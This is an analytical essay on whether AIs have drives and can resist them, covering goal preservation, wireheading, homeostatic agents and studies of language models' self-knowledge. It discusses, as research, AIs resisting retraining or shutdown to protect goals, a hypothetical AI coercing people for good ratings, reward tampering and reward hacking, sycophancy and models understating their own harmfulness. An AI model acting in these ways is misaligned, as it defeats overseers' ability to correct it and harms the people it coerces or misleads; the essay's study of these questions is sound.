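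Defenders of shard theory compare building a kind AI to building aeroplanes. Engineers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds, because they understood how wings produce lift. Similarly, an AI would not need humanity's history if engineers understood how learning produces kindness. This is a fair answer in principle, but nobody has that understanding yet, so the comparison shows at most that the project is not absurd. The idea that an AI learns about people from outside also fits language models less well, because they learn from what people write about pain and affection, and can predict human feelings well. But accurately predicting that someone will be hurt is different from caring about it.

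### Whether an AI could reject its final goal

According to the contraception argument, understanding where a goal came from doesn't change the goal. Some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from human life. People can ask whether the things they want are worth wanting, which Frankfurt describes in terms of second-order desires and Stanovich urges his readers to do. These philosophers argue that a general AI would have to match human abilities, including this one, so it might question and abandon the final goal its developers gave it.

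Wolfhart Totschnig defends a version of this in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), arguing that a general AI may change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reach a related conclusion in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). The usual case for catastrophe, as they reconstruct it, combines the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think these claims rely on different meanings of "intelligence". An AI that surpassed people in general intelligence could reflect on its goals, whereas an AI that was only good at finding means could have any goal, but we would need a separate reason to think it could escape human control.

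In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant AI could, for example, care only about making paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply anything about which goals training is likely to produce.

Bostrom also makes a second argument, which Steve Omohundro had made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent has reason to protect its final goal, since changing the goal would make the agent worse at achieving it. Let U be a score that represents an agent's present goal, and let U′ be a different goal it might adopt. Write π(U) for the plan that does best by U, and π(U′) for the plan that does best by U′. Then

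E[U | π(U)] ≥ E[U | π(U′)]

where E[U | π] is the amount of U that the agent expects if it follows plan π. The inequality holds because π(U) is by definition the plan with the highest expected U.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and could become one that enjoys burning them. Suppose it would save 1,000 books with its present goal and burn 1,000 with the new one. It has to decide while it still loves books, so it prefers the first outcome and refuses the change.

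The dieter is a better example of this argument than of someone rejecting a goal. She gives the cake away to protect her afternoon goal from the preference she will have at midnight. If she began to doubt the diet itself, she would probably ask whether it was making her healthier or happier, which she also wants to be. Her case is good evidence that motives can conflict and that a person can plan on behalf of one of them, but not that anyone can reject all their motives at once without relying on any of them.

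Parenthood is a better example for Totschnig. Bostrom himself points out that someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, and correctly predict that she will come to love the child for its own sake. She willingly acquires a new final goal, but she presumably has reasons, such as wanting a fuller life, and she doesn't give up her old goals. Bostrom allows for other exceptions too. For instance, an agent may benefit from changing its goal if others can see the goal and will treat the agent better for having a different one.

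Totschnig's point about understanding is harder to answer, because the inequality assumes that U can still score outcomes after the agent has learned more. The physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI that aims to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, but then discovers that people have no souls. It cannot protect its old goal, because nothing would count as achieving it. People who lose their religious faith are in a similar position, since many stop believing in salvation without deciding to stop valuing it.

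An AI could therefore lose a final goal by learning that the goal rested on a mistake, but this gives little reason to hope that it would end up with a better one. Müller and Cannon also don't show that reflection would improve an AI's goals. An AI able to question its goal still needs a standard to judge it by, and if it cares only about that goal, it will use the goal itself as the standard. Philosophers who think that moral knowledge can motivate by itself will disagree, but to answer Bostrom they first have to answer Hume's argument that reason alone cannot motivate.

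Much therefore depends on whether an AI has one final goal or several tendencies that it can set against one another, as the dieter does. Even if it has several, which one prevails may have little to do with which is better. An AI's concern for honesty might outweigh its wish to please people, or the reverse.

### Staying away from the reward

People sometimes protect what they care about by avoiding experiences that would teach them to want something else. Someone who expects that heroin would make her want it more than her work or her children has a reason never to try it, however pleasant it would be. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner applies this reasoning to AI, using cocaine as his example.

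He imagines a robot that people train to put away trash by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the thoughts that came before it, and these were about trash. His argument runs as follows:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. The robot's rewarded thoughts have been about putting away trash, so that is what it comes to want.
3. An intelligent robot can foresee that pressing the button itself would make it want to press the button, and that it would then put away less trash.
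4. So it leaves the button alone.

The behaviour that the robot avoids has a name, wireheading, which means stimulating a reward system directly instead of doing what normally triggers it.

Some learning algorithms provably end with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answers this objection by showing what the proofs would imply for people. Suppose a drug is twenty steps away and gives a reward of 1,000, ordinary life at home gives 5 at every step, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Staying home forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, while the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. An agent that had learned the true value of every option would set out for the drug at once. Not everyone does this, and Turner explains that this is because people have not tried everything. A sensible AI wouldn't try everything either, because an agent that tried every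 possible action would soon kill itself.

That answer works better for a robot in a kitchen than for a program in a simulation, where an agent can die a million times and start again. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* notes that some training methods give an agent a large bonus for exploring, and such an agent may well come across the button. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a baby's crib.

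Planning raises a more basic difficulty, because a planner can imagine pressing the button without ever having pressed it. It will leave the button alone, as Turner expects, if it ranks its plans by how much trash they put away, but it will press the button if it ranks them by predicted reward. Turner concedes this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it. The essayist Gwern disagrees, according to the online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, and thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The human example doesn't settle this, since a person who avoids heroin because she foresees addiction is planning, and Turner limited his 2022 argument to methods without planning.

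*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* starts from a similar picture of learning but raises the opposite worry. As learning continues, an agent's motives become a more and more accurate estimate of future reward, until the agent starts to exploit errors in the reward function. For example, an AI whose reward depended partly on human feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to rate it well. Turner would reply that the AI would see this change coming and prevent it. So the disagreement is partly about whether the AI would understand its own learning, and have some control over it, before its motives have changed much.

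Turner's test for a reward optimiser, whether it would choose the reward or the pizza, also raises a problem for his argument. He says in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat it without the pleasure. He adds that pleasure and the brain's reward signal probably differ, but people are still a less clear example of creatures that care about things in the world than his main text suggests.

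The evidence from heroin is also mixed. Many people never use it, but fear of prison, a lack of interest or not knowing a dealer would explain that as well as foresight would. Heroin was cheap and easy to get for American soldiers in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed soldiers who had come home in 1971 and found that about a third had tried heroin there, and about a fifth had become addicted to heroin or another opiate. Some of the others may have refused for the reason Turner gives, but foresight failed often enough that nobody should rely on it to protect an AI's goals.

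In 2022 Turner argued that an AI early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, just as people come to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. He dropped this point in a later essay because a language model learns about reward from text before anyone starts rewarding it. That text may also include the claim that clever AIs always try to get more reward, and the model may act on that claim. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it by itself.

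He distinguishes reward-seeking from a more common problem, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into its code. For evidence on reward-seeking, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that reward was not the model's main goal. It does not show that the model avoided reward as the heroin argument describes, since a model that never thought about its reward function would also have left it alone.

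If Turner is right, his conclusion is only partly reassuring. Pope suggested to him that the robot would probably want control of the button after all, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values in ways the robot would reject. The goal-protection argument applies here too, since an AI that avoids experiences that would corrupt its values might, for the same reason, avoid training that would correct them.

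### Instincts that defeat a plan

The arguments so far mostly assume that an AI that understands its situation will act on that understanding. Alexander questions this by suggesting that future AIs may suffer from weakness of will, because a planner that forms on top of older reflexes may not always overrule them.

The prospect matters because many accounts of AI catastrophe describe a system that devotes every action to a single end. Alexander expects such systems eventually but thinks AIs with divided motives may come first. Suppose a plan takes 100 steps and a reflex has a 1% chance of disrupting each one. If the disruptions are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A slight weakness of will could therefore spoil a long plan, whether to cure a disease or to escape from a laboratory.

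More training should reduce these lapses. If the planner would do better than a reflex in some situation, training on that situation should teach the system to rely on the planner. Alexander accepts this but points out that real systems never get unlimited training, so lapses should be most common in situations that training rarely covered. Researchers can look for this pattern in language models.

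Alexander's account also differs from the usual explanations of human weakness. In Ainslie's theory, the dieter gives in because the cake is close and the benefit of the diet is far off. Alexander's AI would give in because of its training history, even if no reward was near. It might be just as unreliable as the dieter, but it would need different remedies. Moving the cake further away helps the dieter, whereas the AI would have to avoid whatever triggers the reflex or hand that step to a program without that reflex. An AI that could do this would be taking an opposing action, so its weakness would not protect people for long.

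### Whether AIs have drives at all

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, reject a premise that many of these arguments share. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that people want to survive and dominate others because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI did not evolve that way, so they conclude that it will have no such instincts unless someone builds them in, which they see no good reason to do.

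This must be right about hunger, because no language model needs food and nothing in its training resembles a famine. The usual reply is that self-preservation can be an instrumental goal instead of an instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro and Bostrom extend this reasoning to acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal.

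The reply is valid but covers fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. It applies to an AI that plans towards an outcome, realises that someone might switch it off and has some way of preventing that. This kind of self-protection also differs from a drive. A frightened animal stays frightened whether or not its survival serves any further purpose, but an AI that protects itself only to finish a task should stop doing so if it expects a replacement to finish the task equally well. Developers can make use of this difference. However, such an AI has no equivalent of satiation, so if more resources always make success slightly more likely, it always has a reason to acquire more.

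Natural selection could also still shape AIs. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, opens with a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that natural selection will favour AIs that put their own survival first if people program them badly. The paper is more sceptical, comparing the development of AI to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Selfish traits would become likely, however, if AIs began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

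Domestication also has side effects, though. Developers keep and extend the models that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. A model shaped this way may have a strong tendency to flatter even if it has no wish to survive. LeCun and Zador's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it concerns instincts that come from a struggle to survive.

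## Simulated agents with built-in drives

LeCun and Zador argue that AI will have no instincts unless someone builds them in. Some researchers build drives into artificial agents, mostly to model animals. Nobody has a complete list of a person's drives, but the programmer of a simulated agent knows which drives it has and how strong each one is at any moment. The programmer can therefore calculate what the agent should do, including whether it would ever choose to go hungry.

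### Reward as the fall in a drive

Keramati and Gutkin set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe the body as a set of variables, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Each has a set point, the level that suits the body best. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's current state and its set points, so it combines hunger, thirst and other needs into one number. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it lowers D.

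Suppose an agent is six units short of food and eight units short of water. With ordinary distance,

D = √(6² + 8²) = 10

| What the agent consumes | Food deficit afterwards | Water deficit afterwards | New D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units of food | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 units of water | 6 | 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 units of water | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 units of food | −6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The agent gets no reward for eating twelve units of food because this takes it from six units below its set point to six units above, and an excess counts as much as an equal shortage.

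The same calculation produces satiation and sets the agent's priorities, so nobody has to program a rule that tells it to stop eating or to drink first. The first unit of food lowers D by 0.57 and the sixth by only 0.06, while a seventh would raise D again. The first unit of water would lower D by 0.78, so the agent drinks first. After two units of water both deficits are six, and from then on it does best to alternate between food and water.

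The general formula is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m), with n > m > 1

where h₁ is the level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. Setting both exponents to 2 gives ordinary distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, state. (The 2014 paper gives 1 for both, which would simply add up the deviations.) So ordinary distance narrowly fails the condition, because n has to be larger than m.

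The failure matters when an agent has only one need. With ordinary distance and no thirst, every unit of food up to the set point earns a reward of 1, so the next unit is worth no more to a starving agent than to a slightly hungry one. With n = 4 and m = 2, D becomes the square of the deficit. An agent six units short then earns 11 for the first unit and 1 for the last. The other half of the condition, m > 1, makes needs compete. In the example with ordinary distance, where m is 2, six units of food earn only 2, but they would earn 6 if the agent were not thirsty.

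The condition also makes the agent cautious. If D is the square of the deficit, a certain deficit of 5 gives a D of 25, while an even chance of a deficit of 0 or 10 gives an average D of 50.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. Let γ be the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The agent's total discounted reward is

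(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later values of D low, especially the early ones. Without discounting, its total reward would be D at the start minus D at the end, so it could nearly starve for a week and lose no reward as long as it recovered. Discounting, which in Ainslie's theory makes the dieter give in, gives this agent a reason to look after itself promptly.

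The theory fits some animal experiments well. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not a key that delivered the same amount directly into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that an animal judges from taste how much something will lower D. That would also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. But in their model, how full an animal gets depends on what its body receives. An animal that gets all its calories through a vein should therefore soon stop eating, but the dogs in Berridge's review kept eating.

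### Whether such an agent can diet

A homeostatic agent can accept a worse state now to avoid an even worse one later. In one experiment, animals received a cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell less each day, and after eight days it no longer fell. When the cue then came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, even though it first moved them away from their set point. Yoshida and colleagues suggest fever as another case, since a higher temperature helps the body fight an infection.

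The same reasoning can make an agent go hungry. Suppose it has only seed to eat. If it eats the seed, D is 2 at the next step and 8 at each of the two after that. If it plants the seed, D is 6, then 1, then 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of D is 15.7 for eating and 7.7 for planting, so the agent plants the seed and stays hungry. With γ = 0.2, the sums are 3.9 and 6.2, so it eats the seed.

The agent that plants its seed goes hungry now only so that it will be less hungry later, whereas a dieter wants to lose weight for her health or looks. An agent needs another term in its reward to fast for a reason like hers. Keramati and Gutkin add a term for the opposite purpose, to model overeating. Very tasty food earns a bonus T on top of the reward for any fall in D, and the simulated agent ends up permanently above its set point. If D is the square of the deviation, successive mouthfuls past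 the set point raise D by 1, 3, 5 and 7. With a T of 6, an agent that looks one mouthful ahead eats three mouthfuls past the set point and then stops.

A bonus for fasting would work in reverse, and its effect would also be limited. Each further unit of hunger carries a larger penalty than the last, so a fixed bonus keeps the agent fasting only for a while. The agent would fast to death, as ten prisoners did in 1981, only if the bonus kept growing or was very large from the start.

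A programmer could instead make body weight one of the variables in D, with a set point five kilograms below the agent's current weight. Eating would then relieve hunger but move the agent further from its target weight. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that people's financial goals work as set points. If that is true of weight as well, an explicit goal could compete with hunger just as thirst does. The theory does not explain how someone chooses a set point or why she cares about it afterwards. Byrnes would say that an innate drive makes her care, and his opponents would say that she might have been persuaded by a good reason.

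The simulations cannot settle that dispute. In a homeostatic agent, D sets all the goals and planning finds the means, which is how Hume described people. The simulations show that such an agent can restrain itself, and even fast, without a separate faculty of reason that opposes its drives. But programmers designed the agent to work this way, so its behaviour is not evidence that people work the same way.

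Most of these agents also have no self-model. Yoshida and colleagues explain that they usually learn which actions are rewarded in which states, without a separate model of how their internal states change. Their behaviour can still look like foresight. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit in either direction at a time. In a million trials, it never went beyond 40 units, but it had learned only that each step away was punished. Yoshida and colleagues propose agents that can predict their own hunger, as people do. Even that would be only part of a self-model, since the dieter also predicts what her hunger will make her do.

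The standard homeostatic agent discounts future rewards exponentially, so it gains nothing by giving away its cake to avoid eating it later. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman simulated hyperbolic discounters walking through a small town to find food. One kind took the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which led past a doughnut shop, and went into the shop. The other kind predicted that it would go into the shop if it went that way, so it took a longer route.

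That detour is an opposing action in the full sense, and the agent takes it because of its self-model. However, the programmers supplied both the weakness and the accurate self-model that described it. The simulation shows that foresight is enough to produce the detour in an agent that already prefers the café from a distance, but not whether a learning agent would acquire such foresight by itself.

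### Where drives come from

A programmer chose the drives in all these cases, but in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman let them evolve. Their agents lived in a simulated world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was, and it did not change during the agent's life. The action network chose the agent's moves, and a move became more likely if the score rose after it. The researchers did not tell the agents which situations were good. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, and the others starved or were killed by carnivores.

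In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that only evolved or only learned. The agents' inherited evaluation network was a drive in the ordinary sense. Ackley and Littman then followed one successful population for much longer, until it died out. At first, selection preserved the genes that made agents value being near plants. Later those genes began to drift, while the genes for approaching plants became stable. The agents now inherited the behaviour itself, so they no longer needed to learn it from an inherited liking for plants. A drive can therefore be important early in evolution and matter less once a reflex produces the same behaviour.

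Singh, Lewis and Barto also searched for the best reward function in a world where the food was inside boxes that the agent had to learn to open. The agent's fitness depended only on how much food it ate. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. The young agent would have looked to an observer as if it were playing, and by the time food appeared, it had already learned to open the boxes.

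*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), a later paper by two of these researchers and Jonathan Sorg, explains the mismatch. An agent that could learn and plan perfectly would do best if its reward were fitness. Other rewards help because real agents have limited time, memory and foresight. This matters for the contraception argument because it suggests that more capable learners need fewer stand-ins for what their designers want. But it gives no reason to expect an agent to lose a stand-in it already has.

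Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* (September 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of selection. An "id" would decide which activities an AI system continues, stops or changes, and a language model would work out how to carry them out. A surrounding set of permissions and trusted measurements would keep the system within limits. Shkolnikov tested none of this combined system. The experiment used only tiny controllers, each steering a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. The controllers that could sense their surroundings had twenty adjustable numbers each.

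Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. Nothing told the controllers to look for food, but those that kept the body near it lasted longer and left more copies. There were three versions of the world:

- In the first, a weak guiding force already brought the body close to the food. Selection favoured a constant backward push that kept the body moving too slowly to turn. This improved its position without using any sensors. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to steer, and redesigned the world so that the trick would no longer work.
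- In the second, the guiding force relied on out-of-date information, and controllers evolved that used their food sensors. In three runs, they kept the body near food for 68%, 74% and 86% of the time. The best constant push managed 41%, and a controller that Shkolnikov designed by hand managed 67%.
- In the third, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor halfway through. Populations that could no longer evolve fell below 1%, while those that could still evolve recovered to above 41% in all three runs.

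The first world is a small example of selection favouring a behaviour that its designer did not intend. The other two show that selection can produce useful steering and replace it when conditions change. But these controllers do not learn during their lifetimes, and nothing is rewarding or unpleasant to them. They resemble reflexes, or what Stanovich calls short-leash control, more than hunger. Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks, which are 35 years older, are closer to drives. Shkolnikov also acknowledges that the food rule acts as a measure of fitness for the population, though no controller receives it as a goal.

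### Keeping several needs in balance

More recent homeostatic agents use deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and operate in more complex worlds. Yoshida and colleagues survey agents that learn from camera images and control bodies with many moving parts. One simulated agent learned to move its whole body as a side effect of having to find food. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over long periods. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. These agents coped better with complex environments than agents with a single learner for all the needs. The competing learners are a little like Shefrin and Thaler's doers without a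 planner.

Engineers have also applied the idea to machines with no biological needs. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated agents searching for a hidden target. As an agent's battery runs down, it is penalised more heavily for wasteful behaviour. The whole system learned faster and more safely than standard methods, but it had several other new parts, so the battery signal may have contributed little to the improvement.

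These agents have needs that can be satisfied, and some writers on safety hope that an AI with such goals would be less inclined to pursue any one of them without limit. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas tested whether learning agents stop when they have enough. He put them on a five-by-five grid for 400 steps at a time. In the simplest task they could eat as much as they liked, while in others they lost points when their food or water level was too low or too high. He trained agents with three common learning algorithms for about a million steps each, and compared them with an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. He also tried GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, but only once per task.

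| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The tasks with limits were easy enough for the hand-written rules to solve, yet the trained agents did no better at them than random moves. This does not establish that learning agents are greedy by nature, because a total score does not distinguish an agent that ate too much from one that starved. The agents may also have had too little to learn from, since they mainly got penalties for being outside the safe range, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's agents earned a reward for every step towards the set point. The results do show that giving an agent a limited need is not enough to make it respect the limit. Pihlakas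 also saw trained agents that did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the rest, and a small number of tests could easily miss those failures.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) replaced the grid with text and tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each of 100 steps, the model read its current levels and past rewards and replied with how much to consume. The levels also changed at random, with a slight tendency to fall. A model earned one point for each unit it consumed. When a level was more than ten units from its target of 100, the model lost ten points for each unit of deviation.

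Both models mostly kept the level near the target when they had one need to manage, but with two needs, both sometimes pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both needs well for about forty steps, then began adding to the second at nearly every step, and that level ended 227 units over its target. On the last step, the model gained three points for adding three more units and lost 2,270 points for the excess. In another run, it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount until the level was almost 11,000 units too high.

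Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of an AI that maximises one goal at the expense of everything else. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models had begun to copy their own earlier answers. The run of rising requests fits this explanation well, because a system trained to predict text might continue a number series whatever the numbers were for. The paper's examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurred in the ten runs per model. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

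The needs in this experiment were not drives either, because they came from the instructions and nothing in the models' training had made a level of 100 rewarding. A language model that fails to keep two numbers near 100 has failed to follow an instruction, not to resist a tendency of its own. To study how models resist their own tendencies, researchers have to start with tendencies that a model already has from training, and they can't get the strength of those directly from a formula.

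## Tests of whether language models know and resist their trained tendencies

Some trained tendencies surprise even the developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. OpenAI had built a reward model to score answers for a "nerdy" style. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained later versions on ChatGPT's answers.

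To resist this tendency to write about goblins the way the dieter resists her hunger, a model would first have to represent the tendency as its own and then act against it. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately.

### Describing an implanted habit

Researchers can check whether a model describes a habit correctly if they trained the habit into it themselves. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without including any description of it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model that had learned to write computer code with security flaws could state, "The code I write is insecure".

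These models cannot have copied the descriptions from their fine-tuning examples, but they may not have introspected either. Training a model to take risks might also train it to call itself a risk-taker, as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

In their own experiment, the researchers asked models for numerical answers. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. If Macbeth's weight was 80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed the models the weights.

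Both models learned to choose much as the characters did. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using new conversations that contained no earlier choices to look back at. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights that actually guided the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models were not just guessing what most buyers like. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half. The best result from studies of people is about 0.80.

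Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The preferences also belonged to characters the models were playing, so accurate reports of them may not extend to the models' own tendencies.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) showed that very little training is enough to produce such self-descriptions. It used a single rank-1 adapter, one of the simplest possible changes to a model's weights. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity then reproduced the whole effect. This makes it more plausible that the model describes itself without inspecting itself, because the same change could make it both take risks and call itself a risk-taker. However, the patterns differed between habits, so no single pattern controlled self-description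 in general.

### When the habit and the description come apart

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model describes itself differently when its behaviour changes. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

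At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves. In one version of the self-rating, a model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Latest training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
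| Correct trivia answers afterwards | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code afterwards | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, those that gave more harmful answers also tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The self-ratings were therefore informative, but they were a poor guide to whether the retraining had worked. After retraining on the correct trivia answers, the two smaller models rated themselves as much less harmful, although many of their answers were still bad. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten answers to each question, but a developer who relied on the self-ratings would still have thought these models safer than they were.

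The correlation could also arise without self-knowledge. A model that has learned to talk like a villain may call itself one simply as part of that way of talking.

In another experiment, a model got better at following a rule but worse at reporting it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%. The model's score out of 5 for reporting the ban fell from 0.48 to 0.16 when it learned from examples and to 0.07 when it learned from rewards.

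The reward penalised the names of the ingredients in any context, so the model apparently learned to avoid those words altogether, even though it needed them to say what it was avoiding. This may not be the whole explanation, because adding examples of correct self-description to the training did not restore the reports.

### Noticing an injected concept

Another approach is to directly change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, and see whether its reports change too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those on a comparison text. The difference represented the concept "all caps". He then added it to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

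In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, said it detected an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could have revealed it. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and other models less often.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that reads back its own words doesn't qualify. Finally, the model has to represent that it is in the state before saying so. He thinks his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. He also warns that models learn from many human descriptions of introspection, so they can learn to sound introspective even if they aren't.

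In another of his tests, the experimenter inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But when the experimenter also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The model's account of what it had meant therefore depended partly on its past internal state, which the experimenter could fake.

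However, Lindsey's test concerns whether a model can notice an injected concept, which is a passing state rather than a tendency. The dieter can notice at noon that she is hungry without knowing that she will eat the cake at midnight. To plan, she needs to know what she will tend to do later.

### Predicting ordinary behaviour

The least encouraging results come from a study of tendencies that nobody had implanted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a policy while using tools, and asked the models to predict the results. Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

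In the evaluation of sycophancy, for example, models answered exam questions in many subjects, and a user then objected to their correct answers. The researchers recorded how often a model gave in in each subject. When they described this situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would give in, it predicted 0% every time. It also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant in general.

The main measure was whether a model predicted higher rates in the situations where its actual rates were higher. The table gives this correlation, averaged across models and evaluations.

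| Who made the prediction, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, from its own past results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, from the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the exact items | 0.28 |
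| Other models about themselves, from the exact items | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to mean anything, and a model that knew its own tendencies should have done better when the question was about itself. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predict their own behaviour from a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

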